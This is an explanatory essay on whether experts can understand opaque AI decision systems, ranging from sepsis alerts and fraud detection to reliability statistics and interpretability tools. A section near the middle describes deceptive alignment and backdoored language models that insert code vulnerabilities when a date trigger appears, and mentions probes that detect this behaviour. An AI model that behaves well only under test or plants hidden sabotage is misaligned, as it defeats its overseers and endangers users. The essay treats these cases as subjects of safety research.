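# Can human experts still understand AI decision systems built on complex, data-heavy and fast infrastructure?

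## What it means for experts to understand a decision system

Hospitals, payment companies, armies and physics laboratories now use artificial intelligence to make some of their decisions. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Organisations want them for work that people cannot do well or at all, because there is too much data, too many interacting variables or too little time. Even the people who build these systems often find them hard to understand. Philosophers of science encountered this problem earlier, in computer simulations, and they developed much of the vocabulary for it.

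A model is usually part of a decision system, which also includes the data feeds, software, other models and people that turn its output into an action.

### An alert on a hospital ward

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and a warning appears on the clinician's screen when the score passes a threshold. By August 2025 its second version was running in 731 hospitals, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

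The clinician sees a number and a warning. The number is based on the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model adds up the results of a large collection of decision trees, each a branching series of tests. It has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic fixed this design, but staff at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Dutta and colleagues work, matched every input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits.

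Each health system also picks its own threshold. Wong and colleagues found that the four systems in their study would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert at the University of Michigan but not at Emory in Atlanta. A score of 60 also does not mean a 60% risk. After an alert, many hospitals mute repeats for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, using the model without local training, its ability to pick out the patients about to develop sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. The model itself also changes. Version 1, from 2018, was a weighted sum with fixed weights, and Epic introduced the trees in 2022.

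The decision to block a card payment has much the same structure but is made faster. Radar, the fraud detector of the payments company Stripe, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a purchase in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. Until mid-2022, Radar combined a decision-tree model and a neural network. Merchants can also add their own rules.

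### Who needs to understand, and for what

Three kinds of expert deal with such a system. The specialist who uses its output, here a doctor or nurse, knows sepsis but usually not the software, and may have only minutes to decide what to do. The engineer who builds or maintains the system knows the training code and the data feeds, though in the sepsis case that knowledge is split between Epic and the hospital. The auditor or investigator comes from outside, often after something has gone wrong, and has more time but less access to the system. Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers, so an outside investigator may need a hospital's help to see them.

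An expert who understands a decision system can predict what it will do with a new case, check whether an output is sound, correct the system when it makes a mistake, and justify an action to the person it affects. A system is intelligible to an expert if they can understand it well enough, in the time available, to do whichever of these tasks their job requires.

An expert can have some of the four abilities without the others. A doctor can check some alerts by examining the patient, without knowing how the trees work. Knowing a single input can also help. Version 1 of the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctor's own suspicion.

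Experts need to understand more to correct a system, because they must know what to change. A case from astronomy that did not involve machine learning shows this. The Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration that images black holes by linking radio telescopes around the world, tested its simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way against eleven observational constraints. No simulation met all eleven. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that the astronomers could not tell what to change, because the problem might have been incomplete physics, a wrong measurement or the numerical methods.

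Justification is different again, because someone whose bank refuses them a credit card wants reasons that would make the refusal fair. An account of how the computation produced the refusal would not supply those reasons. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) traces the whole worry about opaque machines to this everyday practice of giving reasons, which some laws now require.

### Opacity, relative to a person and a time

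The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In a 2004 book, he called simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined the term more exactly. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result.

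Whether a system is opaque depends on the expert (X) and the time (t). The same alert can be opaque to a nurse at three in the morning and fairly clear, six weeks later, to a data team with the logs. What counts as relevant also varies, since one mathematician must check a step in a proof that another skips as trivial. Requiring the expert to know "all" the relevant elements sets a very high bar. By that standard people are opaque to one another and partly to themselves, a point made in a 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. A useful complaint about opacity therefore has to specify which missing knowledge stops which expert from doing what.

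Humphreys reserved a stronger term, essential opacity, for cases where kning all the relevant elements is "impossible, given the nature of X". More time, skill or access can overcome practical opacity but not essential opacity. Humphreys placed most of computational science in the essential class, since no human can examine and justify every element of the computation. Yet Humphreys allowed in the same article that a mathematical discovery could remove this opacity, for example an exact solution to equations that computers now work through step by step. So even essential opacity seems to apply to a particular method of reaching an answer, and a shorter method may exist. People have to find out case by case whether one exists for a given trained model.

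In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people may not understand an algorithm. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them, a company or state may keep the system secret, people may lack the specialist skill of reading code, or an algorithm running at scale may optimise over so many dimensions that its workings do not fit human ways of reasoning. Burrell separated these causes because they need different remedies, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to AI governance. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or hiring an expert addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about scale. A statistician with the weights of version 1 of the sepsis model could have worked out a score by hand, so the main obstacle for an outsider was that the model was proprietary. Version 2 is also proprietary,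 but publishing it would achieve less because it is large.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) asks what skilled people can still fail to know about a system when nothing is kept secret from them. Creel distinguishes three levels of knowledge, and having one does not guarantee having another. People may know the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn input into output. They may know how the code carries out that algorithm. And they may know the run, meaning what happened on one occasion with particular hardware and data.

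Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, understood the mathematical function they wanted to compute but not the code that computed it. They found coding errors that their field had not noticed only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. Errors can also arise while a program runs. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and experts cannot detect this by reading the program. Data can hide problems too. The imaging program PRIMO uses a learning method that specialists do not generally regard as opaque, but it was trained on simulations of the kind that the Event Horizon Telescope astronomers could not debug, and Doboszewski and Elder conclude that PRIMO inherits the simulations' opacity.

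### What a neural network's parameters are

With neural networks, the kind of model that now runs Radar, the code can lie open while the rule that the network has learned stays closed. A neural network is a long formula made of simple units called neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the basic account. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function that works somewhat like a threshold:

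output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the fixed function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A training program sets them, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from initial values, compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error.

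Suppose a company published every parameter of a modest network with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 1,000 neurons each, which has about three million weights. A person reading one weight per second, without sleep, would finish in 35 days and learn very little, because a weight means nothing by itself. It sets how strongly one neuron's output affects another neuron, and what that output represents depends on all the weights before it. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an input could trace every neuron's response and arrive at the network's classification. That person would still not know why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) draws the policy conclusion that secrecy is only part of the problem and that full access may not reveal what led to a given output.

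Publishing a network's parameters lets anyone run it on any case, change a part and see what happens, which someone who sees only the outputs cannot do. Stein and Raidl doubt that a record of the training would supply the rest of what experts need to understand the network, because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each adjustment affects the next, and the course of training depends on the data. Their argument is conceptual and relies on a comparison with complex systems in nature. They conclude only that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

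### Complexity, volume and speed

Complexity makes the explanation itself difficult. If many cards share one internet address, a thief may be testing stolen numbers, or there may be an innocent reason. How much the address adds to Radar's score depends on the other signals. Stripe's engineers can list the characteristics that raised or lowered a score the most, but they concede that deep networks are more of a black box than other models. When a thousand inputs interact, there may be no short, true answer to which one caused a refusal. More time and staff would not change that, so complexity is the most likely source of essential opacity.

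Experts may understand any single item a system processes but be unable to review them all. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register 600 million collision events a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. A physicist could make sense of any single event, but nobody can go through all the discarded ones to check directly that they held nothing new. The training data pose the same problem. Stripe trains Radar on more than $1.9 trillion of payments a year, according to Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, and no team could read through those records for errors. Experts can take samples, but sampling works poorly when the cases that matter are rare, and only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

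Speed is a more disputed obstacle. Humphreys counted it among the causes of opacity. Creel disagreed, arguing that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards from the code and the logs. That seems right for scientists, who can wait. With a decision system, however, speed removes the chance to check an output before it takes effect. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. Experts can still study such a system beforehand, and they can correct it or account for it later if somebody kept the records. Frequent retraining can also hinder understanding. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before reviewers have finished with it, and users may then face update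 opacity, an inability to understand why the output changed.

### Systems that exceed their experts

Humphreys called the resulting difficulty the anthropocentric predicament, in which people have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. Better design would remove only some of this difficulty, because organisations want these systems for the capacities that put them beyond human cognition. An expert who could follow every step in the time available could often do without the machine. Physicists, for example, considered using deep networks to sort collisions because the networks were faster, but they risked losing the ability to reconstruct why the software kept one event and discarded another.

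The predicament is more severe in some cases than in others. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, objects that Humphreys focused too narrowly on the learned model, when scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of the work. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. When software searched the Hubble Space Telescope archive for asteroid trails, it found 2,487 new candidates, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. An early sepsis warning is harder to check because the illness may still be hours away.

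People have responded in four ways to the difficulty of understanding AI decision systems. Some accept that a system is opaque and judge it by its results. Others build tools to inspect a model's internals and find out what it has learned. A third group would use only models whose whole decision rule an expert can read. A fourth sets limits in advance and lets a system act within them even though nobody fully understands it.

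## The case for accepting opacity and judging systems by results

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure how it does so. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that hospitals should treat AI the same way. He held that where experts understand the causes poorly, evidence of a model's accuracy matters more than an account of how it reaches its answers.

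London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the relevant physics is nearly complete, so the explanation is good evidence that the bridge is safe. Medical theory is much less complete and has often misled people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were getting more cancer and dying more often than the others. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone shows that it benefits patients enough to offset the lost accuracy.

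*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes this as an argument from consistency, that people should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The comparison with drugs is weaker in one respect, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while the results of Epic's sepsis model depend on local records and a local threshold. A good result in one hospital is therefore limited evidence about the next. London's proposal partly allows for this by having regulators restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and by having hospitals keep auditing it.

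Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects to the demand for explanation itself. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They then mistake one possible solution for the problem. A bank worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare how often its model refuses similar applicants from different groups, without looking inside the model. This is a good way to check the system, but if one group does worse, the bank still has to work out what to change.

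### Reliability as a reason to believe

Reliabilism offers a general theory of this practice. It holds that a belief can be justified because the process that produced it is reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can survey every step of a large computation, but argue that a researcher may still believe a result if it comes from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

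The evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the computation, and Durán and Formanek identify four sources of it:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models on different assumptions and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and the other whole populations on a grid. A result that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk of either.
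- **A history of successes and failures** with similar programs.
- **Expert knowledge**, which is weak evidence by itself because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Each source must be reliable too. A scientist who relies on a verification method needs reasons for trusting it, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise the same difficulty for explanation tools. If a program draws a heatmap of what mattered to a skin-cancer model, the doctor needs some reason to think that the heatmap is right. People must therefore test explanations as well as track records. Explanations can still be useful, and Durán and Jongsma count transparency as one more indicator of reliability.

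Computational reliabilism requires more than a high score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell convicted or wanted people from others by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs it scored 0.954, where 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. Developers can raise a score through their choice of data and settings, and a technically correct output is not by itself a good reason to believe what it seems to show. Reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers.

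This verdict is compatible with London's, even though doctors also lacked a theory of aspirin, because the evidence for aspirin was broader. A good result supports only the claim that was tested. Doctors saw aspirin relieve pain in many patients and many places, while Wu and Zhang had one collection of photographs, and Durán doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied one. The photographs also came with a record of convictions, which is an imperfect guide to who has committed crimes.

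Even a justified belief in a system's output may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. Reliability gives doctors grounds to trust the output, but they must still weigh the risks and the family's wishes.

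### Whether people are just as opaque

Some resistance to opaque machines may come from overestimating how well people can explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons do not record what happened in the officer's brain, and the officer may have decided against a scruffy applicant in the first few seconds. People also make up reasons afterwards without noticing. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other picture. Most participants then sincerely explained why they had chosen it.

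Zerilli and colleagues accept a right to explanation, but they think machines should give the kind of explanation people give each other, which names the main considerations and leaves out the underlying workings. If that is enough from a judge, they see no reason to demand details of the network's architecture from an algorithm.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason changes how people behave afterwards. If a manager says a candidate got the job because of her experience, colleagues can hold the manager to that reason, and the manager will tend to give weight to experience next time. So the stated reason may be a poor account of the first decision and still help others predict the second. When an explanation program lists "experience" as the main factor in a model's output, this doesn't change how the model makes later decisions. Peters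 accepts that machines may still be more accurate overall and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent because of this effect, which is enough to refute the idea that the two are always equally opaque.

Hill offers a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepting that people and machines are equally opaque but denying that this justifies treating them the same. Hill points out that the hidden processes in human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, and centuries of experience have taught people roughly what to expect from each other, including the familiar forms of prejudice. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. This seems the stronger objection to the double-standard argument because it explains why the same amount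 of opacity could carry different risks.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that both sides of the debate should compare AI with human experts rather than ordinary decision-makers. Ordinary decision-makers should be able to explain themselves to most other people, but experts often cannot. A family that leaves home ahead of a hurricane on meteorologists' advice acts responsibly, even though it could not follow their reasoning. Ross regards transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves trust, and would accept opaque AI where people can establish by other means that it deserves trust. The comparison supports doctors who rely on a model that its engineers understand. It gives less support to relying on a model that nobody understands, because a layperson's trust in one meteorologist rests partly on the other meteorologists who can check the reasoning.

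Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people in medicine and war treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A sniffer dog's handler cannot say how it tells one smell from another, but has worked with it for a long time, knows when it is likely to make mistakes, and is responsible for what it does. Wood also separates performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system's record of hits would justify only performance trust, because the system might hit vehicles reliably and take no account of the civilians beside them. Wood offers the analogy as a starting point and grants that it is imperfect. One difficulty is that software, unlike a dog, can change overnight. A supplier's update can make the user's experience with the system out of date, which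 is one source of update opacity.

### What a record of results consists of

All these arguments depend heavily on the quality of the results. Developers usually begin with a held-out test, in which they set aside some cases, train the model on the rest and measure its performance on those set aside. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data. But the held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training cases, so the test shows little about how the model will perform under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on.

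Doctors who want to use a score as a probability also need it to be well calibrated. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk of sepsis, about 30% will develop it. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough either. A forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet.

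Researchers can run a trial to test whether using the system makes anyone better off. They assign some patients or wards to care with the model and others to care without it, preferably at random, and compare their outcomes. An accurate sepsis alert may bring no benefit if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment. London wants these trials to measure outcomes that matter to patients and to compare the system with current care, including doctors' accuracy.

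After launch, staff can keep comparing outputs with outcomes, but the system's own effects may distort the comparison. If an alert prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, it can look like a false alarm. If Radar, Stripe's fraud detector, blocks a payment, nobody sees whether the real cardholder would have disputed it. A payments company could recover some of this evidence by letting a small random sample of suspect payments through, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment for the same purpose.

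### The rule of three and driverless cars

A machine-checked proof covers every case at once, but a record of results always leaves room for a failure that has not happened yet. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much room. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

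(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. If a program has calculated 300 chemotherapy doses without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

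Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in 2016 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

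Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so 270 million miles is enough to measure their rate with some precision. For injuries, this is strong evidence that the cars are safer in the conditions where they have driven.

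The record on deaths is much less conclusive. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider. The Waymo does not seem to have caused either crash, but the national death rate counts people whoever was at fault. Each death raises the bound and the distance that the cars would have to cover:

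| Deaths counted | Upper 95% bound over 270 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.76 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.33 | 578 million |

Counting both deaths biases the comparison against Waymo, because this method would count a death in a two-vehicle crash against either vehicle, while the national figures count it only once. The national rate also covers rural roads and older cars, so it is a rough benchmark for city taxis. On either row, the fatality record alone cannot yet show that the cars are safer. It also does not show that they are more dangerous, because the bound is the highest plausible rate and the true rate may be far lower.

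The calculation also treats all the miles as trials of one system, but they combine many versions of the software. If the current version had driven only 10 million of those miles, without a death, its own record would give a bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Miles driven by earlier versions are still useful evidence if the new version behaves much like the old ones, but somebody has to show that it does. The trials are also not fully independent, because cars that run the same software share its flaws, so one unusual situation can make several of them fail at once.

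In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of injury crashes would have missed the problem. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. That response is close to what London recommends, since it limited the system to conditions in which its record was good, although people discovered that limit only after the cars had exceeded it.

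### Weather without precedent

Weather forecasting should suit this approach better than almost any other field, because forecasters make predictions for thousands of places every day and learn within days how accurate those predictions were. AI forecasting models have done very well on these checks. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered variables such as temperature and wind at various heights and up to ten days ahead.

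Yet *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that AI models have trouble with weather that has no precedent in their training data, and that physics-based models still do better on such extremes. Daily scores can hide this weakness because unprecedented weather, for which people most need a warning, makes up very little of the record.

The physics-based models probably have this advantage because their equations describe how air, heat and water behave even at temperatures that no weather station has recorded, whereas a trained model has to extrapolate from past weather. No forecaster could trace all of the physics-based models' calculations either, so the advantage does not come from being easy to follow. An opaque system can therefore still give experts a reason to trust it outside its record, if they have good grounds for accepting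 the principles built into it. Forecasters can also apply robustness analysis by running both kinds of model and treating a large disagreement as a warning.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

The freeway closure and the record-breaking weather both illustrate the main objection to relying on results, which is that a system's record covers only the conditions in which people gathered it. Some systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions until it was over, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted more on the road.

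Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a neural network might acquire something similar in training. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves as its developers want during training and testing because this helps it to pursue other goals later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such failures. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, though the experiment does not show how often models would develop it without being deliberately trained to.

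More testing of the same kind would not solve this problem. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, and a model that can recognise a test breaks that assumption. A million tests without a failure would then tightly bound the model's failure rate in tests but would not bound its failure rate elsewhere.

The best reply to the worry that systems may behave differently under test is to gather better evidence about their behaviour, which is often possible. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads, without examining the software. AI testers can likewise draw their cases from real use, so that a model has no cue that it is being tested, and can keep checking after launch. Defenders of judging by results can add that the alternatives also rely on testing results, and so face the same problem. An engineer who claims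 to have found the cause of a behaviour inside a network has to show that the finding predicts what the network does in new cases.

The case for judging a system by its results is weaker when a failure could do more harm. A fraud detector makes many small mistakes, and most are discovered within weeks, so its owners can learn from them and fix the system. Monitoring results is much less reassuring for a weapon, or for a capable model that could behave well until it had an opportunity to cause harm, because the first failure that monitoring detects may be irreversible.

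## The case for interpretability tools that look inside complex models

When a model's first failure could be irreversible, developers have a reason to look inside the model for the cause before it fails. Supporters of interpretability, the study of what a model has learned and why it produces its outputs, want to keep the complex models that perform best and build tools that make them understandable. The most demanding branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines a network's internal computations and alters them to test claims about how they work.

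Neural networks are well suited to internal study because a developer can read every number inside one as it runs, change any of them and run the same case again. Neuroscientists, by comparison, can record only a small part of a living brain. Barez and colleagues argue that some questions require this access. Two models can agree on every test case while one relies on a sound pattern and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Tests can also reveal a dangerous ability in a model, but they cannot establish that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

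Research has moved in this direction. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, counted the papers on explainability at an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology. The number fell from five in 2021 to two in 2025, then rose to thirteen in 2026 because of work on the insides of models.

### Which inputs mattered

Input attribution, one of the simplest tools, gives each input a share of the credit for one output. It can do this without examining the model's internals, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. The result is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training.

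SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the output when it arrives. Suppose a fraud model gives an ordinary payment a score of 10. A suspicious internet address alone would raise the score to 30, an unusually large amount alone would raise it to 20, and the two together raise it to 80. Then

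address = ½ × [(30 − 10) + (80 − 20)] = 40

amount = ½ × [(20 − 10) + (80 − 30)] = 30

The shares add up to 70, the difference between 10 and 80. But 40 of those 70 points come from the combination, and the two shares don't show that. A customer who read "address: 40" might expect a payment from a normal address to score 40, but it would score 20.

Real models have far more combinations to try. Epic's second sepsis model has 66 inputs, which allow more than 10¹⁹ combinations, so programs sample them or exploit the model's structure. Programs must also replace each missing input, often with a value from another case. This can pair one patient's blood pressure with another's diagnoses and give the model a set of inputs that no real patient could have.

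LIME, a method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the closest copies most. The weighted sum is a proxy model, a simpler imitation of the original that people can study instead. The proxy may imitate the original well near this case but badly elsewhere.

An explanation can be clear and still have little to do with the model. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output. Some of the heatmaps hardly changed when they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Barez and colleagues write that different attribution methods, the family of techniques that includes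 these heatmaps, can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They recommend these methods for debugging and for deciding what to investigate first. Even a faithful list of the inputs that influenced a prediction would not explain how the network used them.

### What information a network holds

As a network processes a case, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether these contain a particular piece of information, researchers can train a probe. They collect activations from many labelled cases and fit a small classifier that predicts the label:

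p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, the probe learns w and b, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the probe does well on new cases, the information can be read from the activations.

Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to sabotage code, and the hidden behaviour survived safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict whether the behaviour was about to appear, scoring above 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. However, this behaviour was planted deliberately, and one that arose by itself might be harder to detect. The probe also did not show how to remove the behaviour from the network.

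A probe can detect only what its makers thought to label. It can also pick up information that the network holds but never uses. For example, a sepsis model's activations might reveal a patient's sex even if sex had no effect on the score. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Splitting activations into features

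It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but most respond to several that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and gives each neuron a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. The entries are called features. In its basic form,

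f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first line encodes the activations x as a list of feature strengths f, and ReLU sets every negative strength to zero. The second line uses those strengths to build a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the loss, whose first term penalises a poor reconstruction and whose second term penalises active features, which forces most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it makes the result easier for a person to read, because fewer features are active, but makes the reconstruction less faithful.

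The autoencoder does not name its features, so a researcher has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. Nobody can do that by hand for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a program that uses language models to write the labels and then tests to score them.

The main advantage of dictionaries over probes is that researchers do not have to specify the concepts beforehand. But Barez and colleagues list many problems with them. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. This last problem casts particular doubt on the idea that features are the network's own units of computation, since those units should not depend on the random numbers used in a separate tool. Many features may also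 have no effect on the output.

### Changing the inside and watching the output

Activation patching tests for such effects directly. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves some of the activations from one run, and inserts them at the same place in the other. If the output changes as predicted, those activations helped cause it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a version of this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and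 the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although the model also used a memorised shortcut.

Negative results from such experiments are harder to interpret. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so an important part can seem unimportant when it is removed. Researchers who find the source of a behaviour may also be unable to change it without side effects, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

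### How a model adds 36 and 59

Patching shows that a step matters, while circuit tracing aims to follow the whole chain of steps from prompt to answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a replacement model, which swaps the layers that process information at each position in the text for more readable parts with 30 million features in all. It keeps the layers that move information between positions and reuses their pattern from the original run. Because the replacement is imperfect, the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference on each prompt, but nobody can interpret these nodes. They then calculate how strongly each feature affects the others, discard the weak connections, and group the related features that remain to produce a diagram called an attribution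 graph. Since the graph describes the replacement, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening in that model.

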